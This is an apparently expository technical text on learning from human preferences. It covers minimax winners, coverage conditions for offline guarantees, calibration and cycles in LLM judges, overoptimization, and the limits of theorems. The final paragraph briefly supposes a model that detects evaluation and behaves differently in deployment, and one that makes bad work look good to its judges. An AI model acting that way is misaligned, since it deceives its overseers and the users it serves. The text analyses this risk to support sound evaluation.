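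The theorem assumes that the preference probabilities are known and that the policy can set each response's probability separately, so it doesn't give the number of labels needed. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Ye and colleagues (2024) also cover learning the preferences, online and offline, for a finite class of preference functions.

Munos and colleagues tested practical versions on text summarization, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. A policy trained only against the initial model beat that model 94% of the time but lost to an RLHF baseline 85% of the time. The best Nash-MD variant, whose opponent was close to the current policy, beat the baseline 60% of the time. These results are good evidence against training only against a fixed weak opponent, but weaker evidence against reward models because, as Munos and colleagues point out, the two methods learned from different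 models of the annotators.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) also targets general preferences, including cycles in which every judge agrees on every pair. It approximates the self-play updates by supervised learning on batches of responses from the current model. Fitting errors add to the regret in the self-play argument, so that argument alone doesn't establish how many labels are needed. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most later methods still update response probabilities directly. It proves that the last policy converges for a parameterized version of Online IPO, a direct alignment method that uses self-play.

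### Why covering one winner is not enough

With a reward function, pessimistic offline methods such as χPO need the data to cover only the comparator policy. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee for general preferences. Their proof uses one prompt and four responses, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ tie with one another, and there are two possibilities for $d$:

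| | Margin of $d$ over $a$ | Over $b$ | Over $c$ | Unbeaten responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | $a$ and $c$ |
| Problem 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $b$ and $d$ |

Suppose the reference policy gives $a$ and $b$ half the time each. The data then cover a minimax winner in both problems, with a density ratio of only 2. But the labels are coin flips in both problems, so the algorithm can't distinguish them, even if it is given the table.

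For any policy $\pi$, the duality gaps in the two problems are

$$\mathrm{DG}_1 = 2\max\{0,\; \pi(b) - \pi(c),\; \pi(d)\}, \qquad \mathrm{DG}_2 = 2\big(\pi(a) + \pi(c)\big).$$

Since twice the maximum is at least $\pi(b) - \pi(c) + \pi(d)$, the two gaps add up to at least $1 + \pi(a)$. Every algorithm therefore has an average gap of at least ½ in at least one of the two problems, which means that some opponent beats its policy at least 62.5% of the time on average. Huang and colleagues state a lower bound of 1/8. Their case analysis skips some policies, but the sum above covers all of them. Without response $c$, the construction would fail, because "always $d$" would be unbeaten in both problems.

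This example couldn't occur if a reward function fit the preferences. If $a$ ties with $b$ and nothing beats $a$, then both have the highest reward, so nothing beats $b$ either. With general preferences, $d$ can beat $b$ but not $a$, so the choice between two well-covered responses can depend on a response that the data don't contain.

### Local coverage and iterated χPO

The data must therefore also cover the strongest opponents. Huang and colleagues' iterated version of χPO first fits a preference function by least squares. It then starts from the reference policy and repeatedly updates the policy by regression on $m$ unlabelled pairs, using the estimated preference over the current policy as a reward. Each update includes χPO's mixed penalty and a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The algorithm returns the mixture of all the policies.

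Let $\mathrm{subopt}(\hat\pi, C)$ be the difference between the largest margin that any opponent achieves over $\hat\pi$ and the largest margin among opponents whose chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is at most $C$ on every prompt. Up to constants, with high probability,

$$\mathrm{DG}(\hat\pi) \lesssim \min_{C \ge 1}\big\{\mathrm{subopt}(\hat\pi, C) + C\,(\varepsilon_n + \varepsilon_m)\big\}.$$

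Here $\varepsilon_n = \log(|\mathcal{L}|\,|\Pi|/\delta)/\sqrt{n}$ shrinks with more labelled comparisons, and $\varepsilon_m = V_{\max}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/\sqrt{m}$ shrinks with more unlabelled pairs. $\mathcal{L}$ is the class of preference functions, and $V_{\max}$ bounds a combination of implicit rewards. The method succeeds if some well-covered opponent does almost as well against the learned policy as the best opponent overall. If $d$ were gibberish that lost to everything, the data wouldn't need to contain it. But in the impossibility example, $d$ can be the only response that beats the learned policy, and its divergence from the reference policy is infinite.

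This local condition is much weaker than covering every policy, but it depends on $\hat\pi$, so a developer can't check it before training. The bound is proportional to $C$, whereas χPO's bound for rewards is proportional to the square root of its coverage coefficient. Ten times worse coverage can therefore require a hundred times as many labels, compared with ten times as many for χPO. The classes must contain both the true preference function and the ideal result of every policy update.

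### Online learning with bilinear preferences

An online learner can collect the missing comparisons. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, assume that each response has $d$ known features and that

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \mu\big(\phi(x,a)^\top \Theta^\star \phi(x,b)\big),$$

where μ is a link function such as the sigmoid, and $\Theta^\star$ is an unknown matrix with $\Theta^{\star\top} = -\Theta^\star$, so that swapping the responses reverses the sign. Two features are enough for the cycle. Place the thorough, concise and friendly answers on a circle, 120 degrees apart, and let $\Theta^\star$ have the entries 0.8 and −0.8 off the diagonal. Each answer then beats the next with probability 2/3. The model also includes linear rewards, if one of the features is constant.

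Their algorithm estimates $\Theta^\star$ by maximum likelihood in each round and computes the equilibrium of the regularized game for that estimate. It then samples one response from this equilibrium policy and the other from a fixed exploration policy. The *feature diversity* assumption requires the exploration policy to cover every direction, meaning the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$ is at least some $\lambda > 0$. Because feature vectors have length at most 1, $\lambda$ can't exceed $1/d$.

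Regret sums, over all rounds, how far the equilibrium policy's regularized win rate against its strongest opponent falls below ½. (Without regularization, this is a quarter of the duality gap defined above.) For a KL penalty of strength β, the regret is at most of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{\kappa\, d^4 \log^2(T/d)}{\beta\lambda},\;\; d^2\sqrt{\frac{\kappa T}{\lambda}}\,\log(T/d)\right\}.$$

The first term is polylogarithmic in $T$. The second doesn't contain β, so it also holds without regularization, where it gives the usual $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

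The fast rate has two causes. Any error in the estimated matrix cancels when a policy plays itself, so the error matters only to the extent that the strongest opponent differs from the learned policy. The penalty keeps these two policies close when the gap is small. Together, these effects make the gap proportional to the squared error. This argument works for every strongly convex penalty, not just KL. A KL-specific bound that Lee and colleagues cite holds without feature diversity, but it contains a factor of $e^{9/\beta}$.

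The constants are large even for small problems. With $d = 10$, λ = β = 0.1 and κ = 4, and ignoring unspecified constants, the $\sqrt{T}$ term falls below the trivial limit of $T/2$ only after about 500 million rounds. The polylogarithmic term becomes smaller than the $\sqrt{T}$ term after about 18 billion rounds. The regret also excludes the exploration policy's responses, which never improve.

The algorithm relies on an oracle that returns the exact equilibrium for any estimated matrix, so the theorem bounds the data needed to learn the preferences but not the computation needed to find the equilibrium. For language models, SPO and Nash-MD only approximate this equilibrium.

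### Is an unbeaten policy a good policy?

The best argument for minimax winners is that they exist even when no single response is best. For any single answer in the cycle, two thirds of the judges prefer some other answer, but no answer is preferred to the uniform mixture more than half the time. If a reward function does explain the labels and the policy can choose freely for each prompt, always giving the highest-reward response is a minimax winner, so seeking a minimax winner generalizes maximizing reward. Swamy and colleagues add that if two populations share a minimax winner, it is also a minimax winner for the merged population.

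A minimax winner can leave a significant part of the population consistently unhappy, though they also claim it never does. If 51% of judges always prefer one response and 49% always prefer another, the only minimax winner always gives the first. With an exact tie, every policy is a minimax winner, including one that ignores half the judges. Minimax winners randomize because of cycles in the preferences rather than disagreement alone.

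Win rates also don't measure how much better a response is. Suppose a developer can only choose between two policies or mix them. The first is better by 2 units of reward on 60% of prompts, and the second is better by 10 units on the rest. Bradley-Terry judges prefer the first policy's response 53% of the time, so it is the minimax winner, although its average reward is 2.8 lower. This conflict would not arise if the policy class included a policy that gave the better response to every prompt, but improving a real model on some prompts can make it worse on others. Random transitions cause the same problem, as in the earlier example where judges usually preferred a safe policy with half the expected reward.

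If a developer trusts the reward scale, these examples are a reason to maximize reward. But when the preferences are cyclic, the labels don't determine a reward scale, and the fitted reward depends on which pairs are in the dataset. Having different annotators compare the same triples of responses many times would show whether cycles are common and strong enough to justify the more demanding coverage conditions. If the pooled preferences are nearly transitive, using a reward model sacrifices little and gives better offline guarantees.

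## Judging whether a guarantee covers a training run

Before citing a theorem in support of a training run, a developer can test its assumptions in several ways, such as by comparing the same triples repeatedly. These tests can show that an assumption fails but can't prove that the assumptions hold.

The first check is to compare the theorem with the run's configuration, which requires no new data. The χPO theorem, for example, assumes that the reference policy generated both responses in every pair. In the PRISM data that Liu and colleagues use, many different models generated the responses. The relevant density ratios are then relative to those models, whose response probabilities the developer often doesn't have. The theorem and the run must also match in their loss, sampling scheme, comparator and objective (true or regularized reward).

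| Assumption | What to measure | Evidence of failure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference model is correct | Predicted and observed preference rates on held-out pairs, log-odds across triples | Systematic gaps in either | Whether the model holds for pairs nobody compared |
| The class contains the true reward or optimal policy | Held-out loss above the labels' own noise | An excess that more data and training don't remove | Whether the class fits outside the data |
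| The data cover the comparator | Density ratios of the comparator's responses | Large ratios on a noticeable share of them | Coverage of the optimal policy |
| Training reached the stated objective | Loss across seeds and longer runs | Another run with a clearly lower loss | Whether a better solution exists that no run found |
| Deployment matches training | Prompt types, fresh labels from the intended judges | A different mix of prompts, or judges who disagree | Future prompts and users |

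### Calibration on held-out pairs

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted preference rates match the observed ones. For example, among pairs where it predicts 70%, judges should choose the favoured response 70% of the time. Calibration is usually summarised by the expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by grouping held-out pairs into bins by predicted probability and averaging the gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.

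Label noise alone gives even a perfectly calibrated model a positive expected calibration error (ECE), about 3 percentage points with 1,000 pairs in ten equal bins. A developer can find the right baseline by simulating labels from the model's own predictions.

A model can have a low ECE and still predict the wrong probabilities, because errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance that judges will choose the favoured response for pairs on two topics, but they choose it 60% of the time on one topic and 80% on the other. If each topic has the same number of pairs, the ECE is zero even though the model is wrong about both. Repeating the test separately by topic, response length and annotator group helps reveal these errors.

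Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model scores four candidate responses to each prompt. They converted the scores into the probability that each response is best and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of these probabilities. Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The benchmark measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is correct, not whether it matches human preference rates. If 70% of people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, a reward model that predicts exactly 70% looks underconfident on the benchmark. Thies and colleagues did not establish how miscalibration affects the policies trained on these models.

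*InfAlign* (2024) uses "calibration" in another sense, comparing a response's score with its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. It found that a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data was miscalibrated in this sense on most of ten test prompts. The true reward could also fail this test, because the Bradley-Terry model does not require rewards to be evenly spaced.

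### Consistency across triples

Counting cycles is the easiest way to test consistency, but noise produces cycles even when a reward function explains the preferences. If three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0 and a Bradley-Terry judge labels each pair once, the labels form a cycle 13% of the time. For three equally good responses, the rate is 25%. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 as judges in long-form question answering. These rates alone neither support nor refute the Bradley-Terry model.

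Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, largely avoid this problem by using the probabilities that the judge assigns to its two possible verdicts, averaged over both orders of presentation. They compared three models' answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval. GPT-4-Turbo had cyclic preferences on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%, depending on which three models were compared. GPT-4-Turbo had the most cycles when the three models were similar in quality. No cycles between models remained after the preferences were averaged over instructions, so a consistent leaderboard is not evidence that a judge's preferences are consistent on individual prompts. Both judges are old, so a current judge needs its own test.

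*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that when LLM judges reasoned before giving a verdict, their pairwise rankings became more accurate but also less consistent (more intransitive).

The distribution of cycles over prompts also matters. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four AI judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar conclude that inconsistency is widespread despite the low averages. Part of this contrast arises because eight summaries form 56 triples, so each document has many chances to contain a cycle. If cycles occurred independently at a rate of 0.8%, about 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the 33% observed for that judge. For the judge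 with a rate of 4.1%, independence would predict 90%, but the observed figure was 50%, so its cycles were concentrated in fewer documents, with 30% of triples cyclic in the worst one.

Chawla, Thompson and Young give the strongest evidence against a single reward in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items many times, with four wordings and in both orders. Under any reward function with an increasing link, a judge who usually prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. In nearly all cases, the models violated this condition by more than noise could explain, and the violations remained significant when the wording and order were fixed. However, the items were jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotopes,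 not rival responses to a prompt, so the size of the effect in preference data is still uncertain.

Chawla and colleagues attribute the violations to a mixture of consistent orderings inside one model, much like the pooled annotators in the section on preference models. The mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did. But the mixture fitted to Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering on three of the four tasks, so mixing probably doesn't explain every violation.

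For actual preference data, the most useful test is whether log-odds add up across a triple. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) extends this test to larger sets of comparisons with a decomposition that separates the part that fits one ranking from the cyclic parts. In the earlier example of engaged and indifferent annotators, the log-odds of A over B and B over C add up to 1.60, while the log-odds of A over C are 1.05. Detecting this 0.55 difference at two standard errors takes about 190 labels for each of the three pairs. Averaging the differences over many triples requires fewer labels per triple, but the labels must still come from different people.

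### Density ratios and coverage

A developer can compute the density ratio of any given response and, as Huang and colleagues point out, can measure $V_{\max}$ and control it by clipping. Estimating the average ratio is much harder, because rare responses can dominate it. In the earlier example, the policy gives one response 1% of the time but the reference policy almost never gives it, so the average ratio is about $10^{16}$. A sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing that response, in which case the estimated average is about 1. Sampling can therefore reveal poor coverage, but a low estimate doesn't establish that coverage is good.

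Reporting the share of responses whose ratio exceeds a threshold is more robust. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, call this share the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{x \sim \rho,\, a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{comp}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. When each response is either right or wrong, the share of the comparator's responses with a probability ratio (comparator to model) of N or more provably determines, up to constants, how far best-of-N falls short of the comparator. If 5% of the comparator's responses have a ratio of 100 or more, sampling on the order of 100 responses still leaves a shortfall of about 5%.

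In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data distribution improved steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than the KL divergence did. These results support measuring ratios in the tail, but the experiments used pre-training followed by selection with a correct reward, so they don't test how coverage affects learning from noisy preferences, where the reward also has to be estimated.

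As with the earlier coefficients, a developer can compute the coverage profile only for a known comparator, such as an earlier release.

### Overoptimization as a test of the guarantee

Experiments have found overoptimization both with separate reward models and with direct methods.

*APLOT* (2025) trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B on 40,000 comparisons and used them for best-of-N selection on 300 prompts from outside the training distribution. A larger reward model measured the true quality. For several baseline methods, quality stopped rising or fell once the KL divergence from the original model exceeded 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 20 responses. Quality kept rising with the paper's own method, but the people who developed that method also ran the comparison.

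The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for DPO and related methods at larger KL divergences, even before training completes one pass over the data. It also reports that retraining reward models on fresh feedback slows the decline, though each round helps less than the one before.

No single KL limit is safe for every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models online using an objective with no reference-policy penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at KL divergences that caused no immediate collapse in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models.

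Many such experiments use a "gold" reward model both to label the data and to evaluate the result. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), the gold model matched 75.2% of the held-out preference labels. Because a reward function exists by construction, this design is good for isolating coverage but can't reveal damage from cyclic or pooled human preferences.

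In a real run, overoptimization can come from poor coverage or from a wrong preference model. To tell which, a developer can collect fresh comparisons between the trained policy and the reference policy, and check whether the fitted reward predicts the results. If it doesn't, the developer can refit the reward with some of these comparisons included and test it on the rest. A smaller error suggests that coverage was the problem. If the error persists, the likely cause is the preference model or the reward class.

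Human ratings can also forecast gains before training. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, approximate the gain in human-rated quality at a KL divergence of $d$ by

$$A\sqrt{d} + Bd.$$

The coefficient $A$ is the product of $\sqrt{2}$, the correlation between the proxy reward and human quality, and the standard deviation of human quality. $B$ measures how the gain starts to level off or accelerate. With a correlation of 0.5, the first term predicts a gain of 0.22 standard deviations at $d = 0.1$.

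They estimated both coefficients on 30% of the items in datasets of repeatedly rated summaries, translations and stories, and tested the forecasts on the rest. Including $B$ reduced the error. When they ran real DPO training with three seeds, the gain was only about half of what the idealized calculation gave at the same divergence. The forecasts also stop at $d = 0.1$, whereas the DPO runs on Reddit summaries described earlier ended at 45 and 69. The method can therefore show whether optimizing a proxy starts in the right direction, but not whether a long run will overoptimize.

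### Whether training reached its objective

The earlier likelihood analysis still holds if the optimization error is well below the statistical error in the average loss, which is of order 0.01 for a log class size of 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons. This is hard to check because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. If a second run reaches a clearly lower loss, the first one failed. Runs that reach similar losses are only weak evidence of success, since they may all miss the same solution.

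Two-stage RLHF allows a better test, because the fitted reward $\hat r$ is explicit. By the identity behind DPO, at the exact KL-regularized optimum

$$\hat r(x,a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}$$

has the same value for every response to a prompt. A developer can sample several responses per prompt and compute how much this quantity varies. At β = 0.1, for instance, two responses whose fitted rewards differ by 1 should have log ratios that differ by 10. Large variation shows that training hasn't reached the optimum. Small variation is weaker evidence, because the samples may not include a high-reward response that the policy has never learned to give.

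A small gradient is even weaker evidence in general. Li and colleagues bound the optimization error by the size of the gradient, but only under the strong assumptions described earlier. Their bound also divides by the smallest positive eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix, so it becomes very loose if the features hardly vary in some directions.

### Prompts and annotators at deployment

An AI judge can replace human annotators in a theorem only if its preferences are the ones the developer wants to satisfy. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human and AI preferences differed substantially for long answers with citations, and that the differences varied between datasets. Some AI judges seemed to respond to superficial features such as response length or the year of a citation. A developer should have people relabel a sample of the AI-labelled pairs, preferably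 with prompts from real use. With 400 pairs, the measured rate of agreement between the people and the AI judge has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

Prompts need a similar comparison, since a good average can hide a large loss on one type of prompt. Suppose the reward range is 3 and a policy's average loss is 0.3. The policy could match the optimal policy on 90% of prompts and lose the full 3 on the other 10%. If that 10% consists of medical questions, and half of the prompts in deployment are medical questions, the average loss in deployment is 1.5. A developer can reweight held-out results to match the expected mix of prompts, but only for types of prompts that the held-out set contains.

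### One audit with numbers

Suppose a developer trains with χPO on 100,000 comparisons and claims that the theorem protects the run. Assume that every check so far has gone well, and use these values:

- $R_{\max} = 3$, so the strongest preference between two responses is 95%;
- $V_{\max} = 6$, or twice the reward range;
- a coverage coefficient of $C = 100$ for the comparator;
- a log class size of 1,000, including the small contribution from δ.

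The last two values are generous. By the grid argument for linear rewards, a log class size of 1,000 corresponds to fewer than 100 features, while the final layer of a language model has thousands. The bound without its constant is

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} = 6 \times 403 \times \sqrt{\frac{100 \times 1{,}000}{100{,}000}} \approx 2{,}400.$$

The theorem's bound for this run is above 3. No policy can lose more than 3, so the theorem gives no information about the run. Lowering the bound to 3 would take about 65 billion comparisons, and lowering it to 0.3 would take about 6.5 trillion.

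The figure of 2,400 also depends on using the best β for this comparator, about 24. With such a strong penalty, the optimal policy for χPO's objective gives no response more than 1.12 times its reference probability, so training would barely change the model. At a more typical β of 0.1, the overoptimization term alone is about 590,000.

The bound is very sensitive to $R_{\max}$, which nobody can measure well. If judges prefer some response 99.3% of the time instead of 95%, $R_{\max}$ is 5. With $V_{\max}$ at twice $R_{\max}$, the bound rises from 2,400 to 220,000. A dataset with one label per pair can't rule out a preference that strong.

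Measured accuracy can replace the most pessimistic part of the calculation. Suppose repeated labels on held-out pairs show that the model's average log loss is 0.005 above the level due to label noise. By Pinsker's inequality, the root-mean-square error in preference probability is then at most 5 percentage points. If the implicit gaps also stay within the reward range, dividing by the smallest slope of the sigmoid gives a reward error of at most 1.1. Multiplying by $\sqrt{C} = 10$ gives 11 for the comparator's part of the bound, which is more than 200 times smaller than 2,400 but still well above 3.

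A direct evaluation is far more informative than the theorem about the model that training produced. With 1,000 fresh comparisons against the reference policy, the margin of error on the win rate is about 3 percentage points. But the evaluation doesn't measure how much better another policy could have been, which is what the theorem addresses.

### Using a vacuous bound to choose an algorithm

A bound of 2,400 can still show which quantities matter. The number of comparisons and the size of the class affect both χPO and DPO, but χPO needs coverage only of a good comparator, which is an important difference from DPO. Its penalty also limits density ratios far more tightly than DPO's. These limits are properties of the optimal policies, so they don't depend on a loose proof.

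Guarantees give the strongest evidence that one method is better than another when they include a lower bound for one and an upper bound for the other. In the two-prompt example of Huang and colleagues, DPO converges slowly at every β and χPO does not. This is a good reason to consider χPO when there are many rare responses and the dataset is fixed.

Comparing two upper bounds is much less reliable. With the same numbers, and $C_{\mathcal{R}}^2 = 100$, FREEHAND's bound without its constant is 22. Taken literally, the bounds imply that χPO needs about 12,000 times as many comparisons as FREEHAND, but no result shows that it needs that many. Much of the ratio comes from how each proof converts preference probabilities into rewards.

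The individual terms of a bound can mislead in the same way. Lowering $R_{\max}$ from 3 to 2, and $V_{\max}$ from 6 to 4, reduces the number of comparisons that χPO's bound requires by a factor of about 120. Based on the noise in the labels, the factor may be closer to 2.3, since the number of comparisons needed to estimate the largest gap grows like κ. The bound's dependence on coverage matches a lower bound, so there is better support for improving coverage than for narrowing the reward range.

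A worst-case advantage may also disappear after ordinary tuning. In the experiments described earlier, DPO's best setting did about as well as χPO's, and XPO's lead over iterative DPO was within the variation between seeds. A developer should therefore use the theory to choose which conditions to test, such as rare good responses or long training, and then choose between the methods based on the results.

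### What a valid guarantee leaves out

Even if every assumption holds, the "true reward" in the theorem is whatever function explains the labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If annotators choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60% of the time, the wrong answer's true reward is 0.41 higher. The guarantee then implies that more labels make the policy more likely to give the wrong answer.

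Differences between users cause a subtler problem. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues for preferences that depend on something hidden from the learner. When pairs are drawn uniformly, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average probability of winning, not by their average value to users.

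Suppose 70% of users prefer response X to response Y by 1 unit, and the other 30% prefer Y by 3 units. Each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. X wins 52.6% of comparisons, so its fitted reward is 0.10 higher, although Y is better by 0.2 for the average user. With only two responses, a reward function fits the pooled labels perfectly, so calibration is perfect and there are no triples to test. No check in the audit would detect the problem.

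The guarantee also concerns an average over prompts. A failure that loses the full 3 units of reward on one prompt in 10,000 adds only 0.0003 to the average loss, far below any error that a realistic bound could exclude. The reward range also caps the loss assigned to any single failure. With $R_{\max} = 3$, the worst possible response loses to the best one 95% of the time, whether it is useless or leads to someone's death. Representing a harm 100 times as large as an ordinary one-unit difference would require $R_{\max}$ to be at least 100, and the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ would then be about $10^{87}$. Developers therefore have to test for rare severe failures separately, with prompts chosen to provoke them.

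The theorem treats a policy as a table of response probabilities and doesn't restrict the entries for prompts that never occur in the training distribution, because those prompts contribute nothing to the average. A policy can therefore satisfy the guarantee and behave arbitrarily on them. This allows strategic behaviour, since a model that can distinguish evaluation from deployment could give excellent responses to every prompt that resembles the training data and different ones when it detects real use. A model that learns to make bad work look good to its judges can even earn a high true reward on the training prompts, because the theory defines quality only from the judges' labels.
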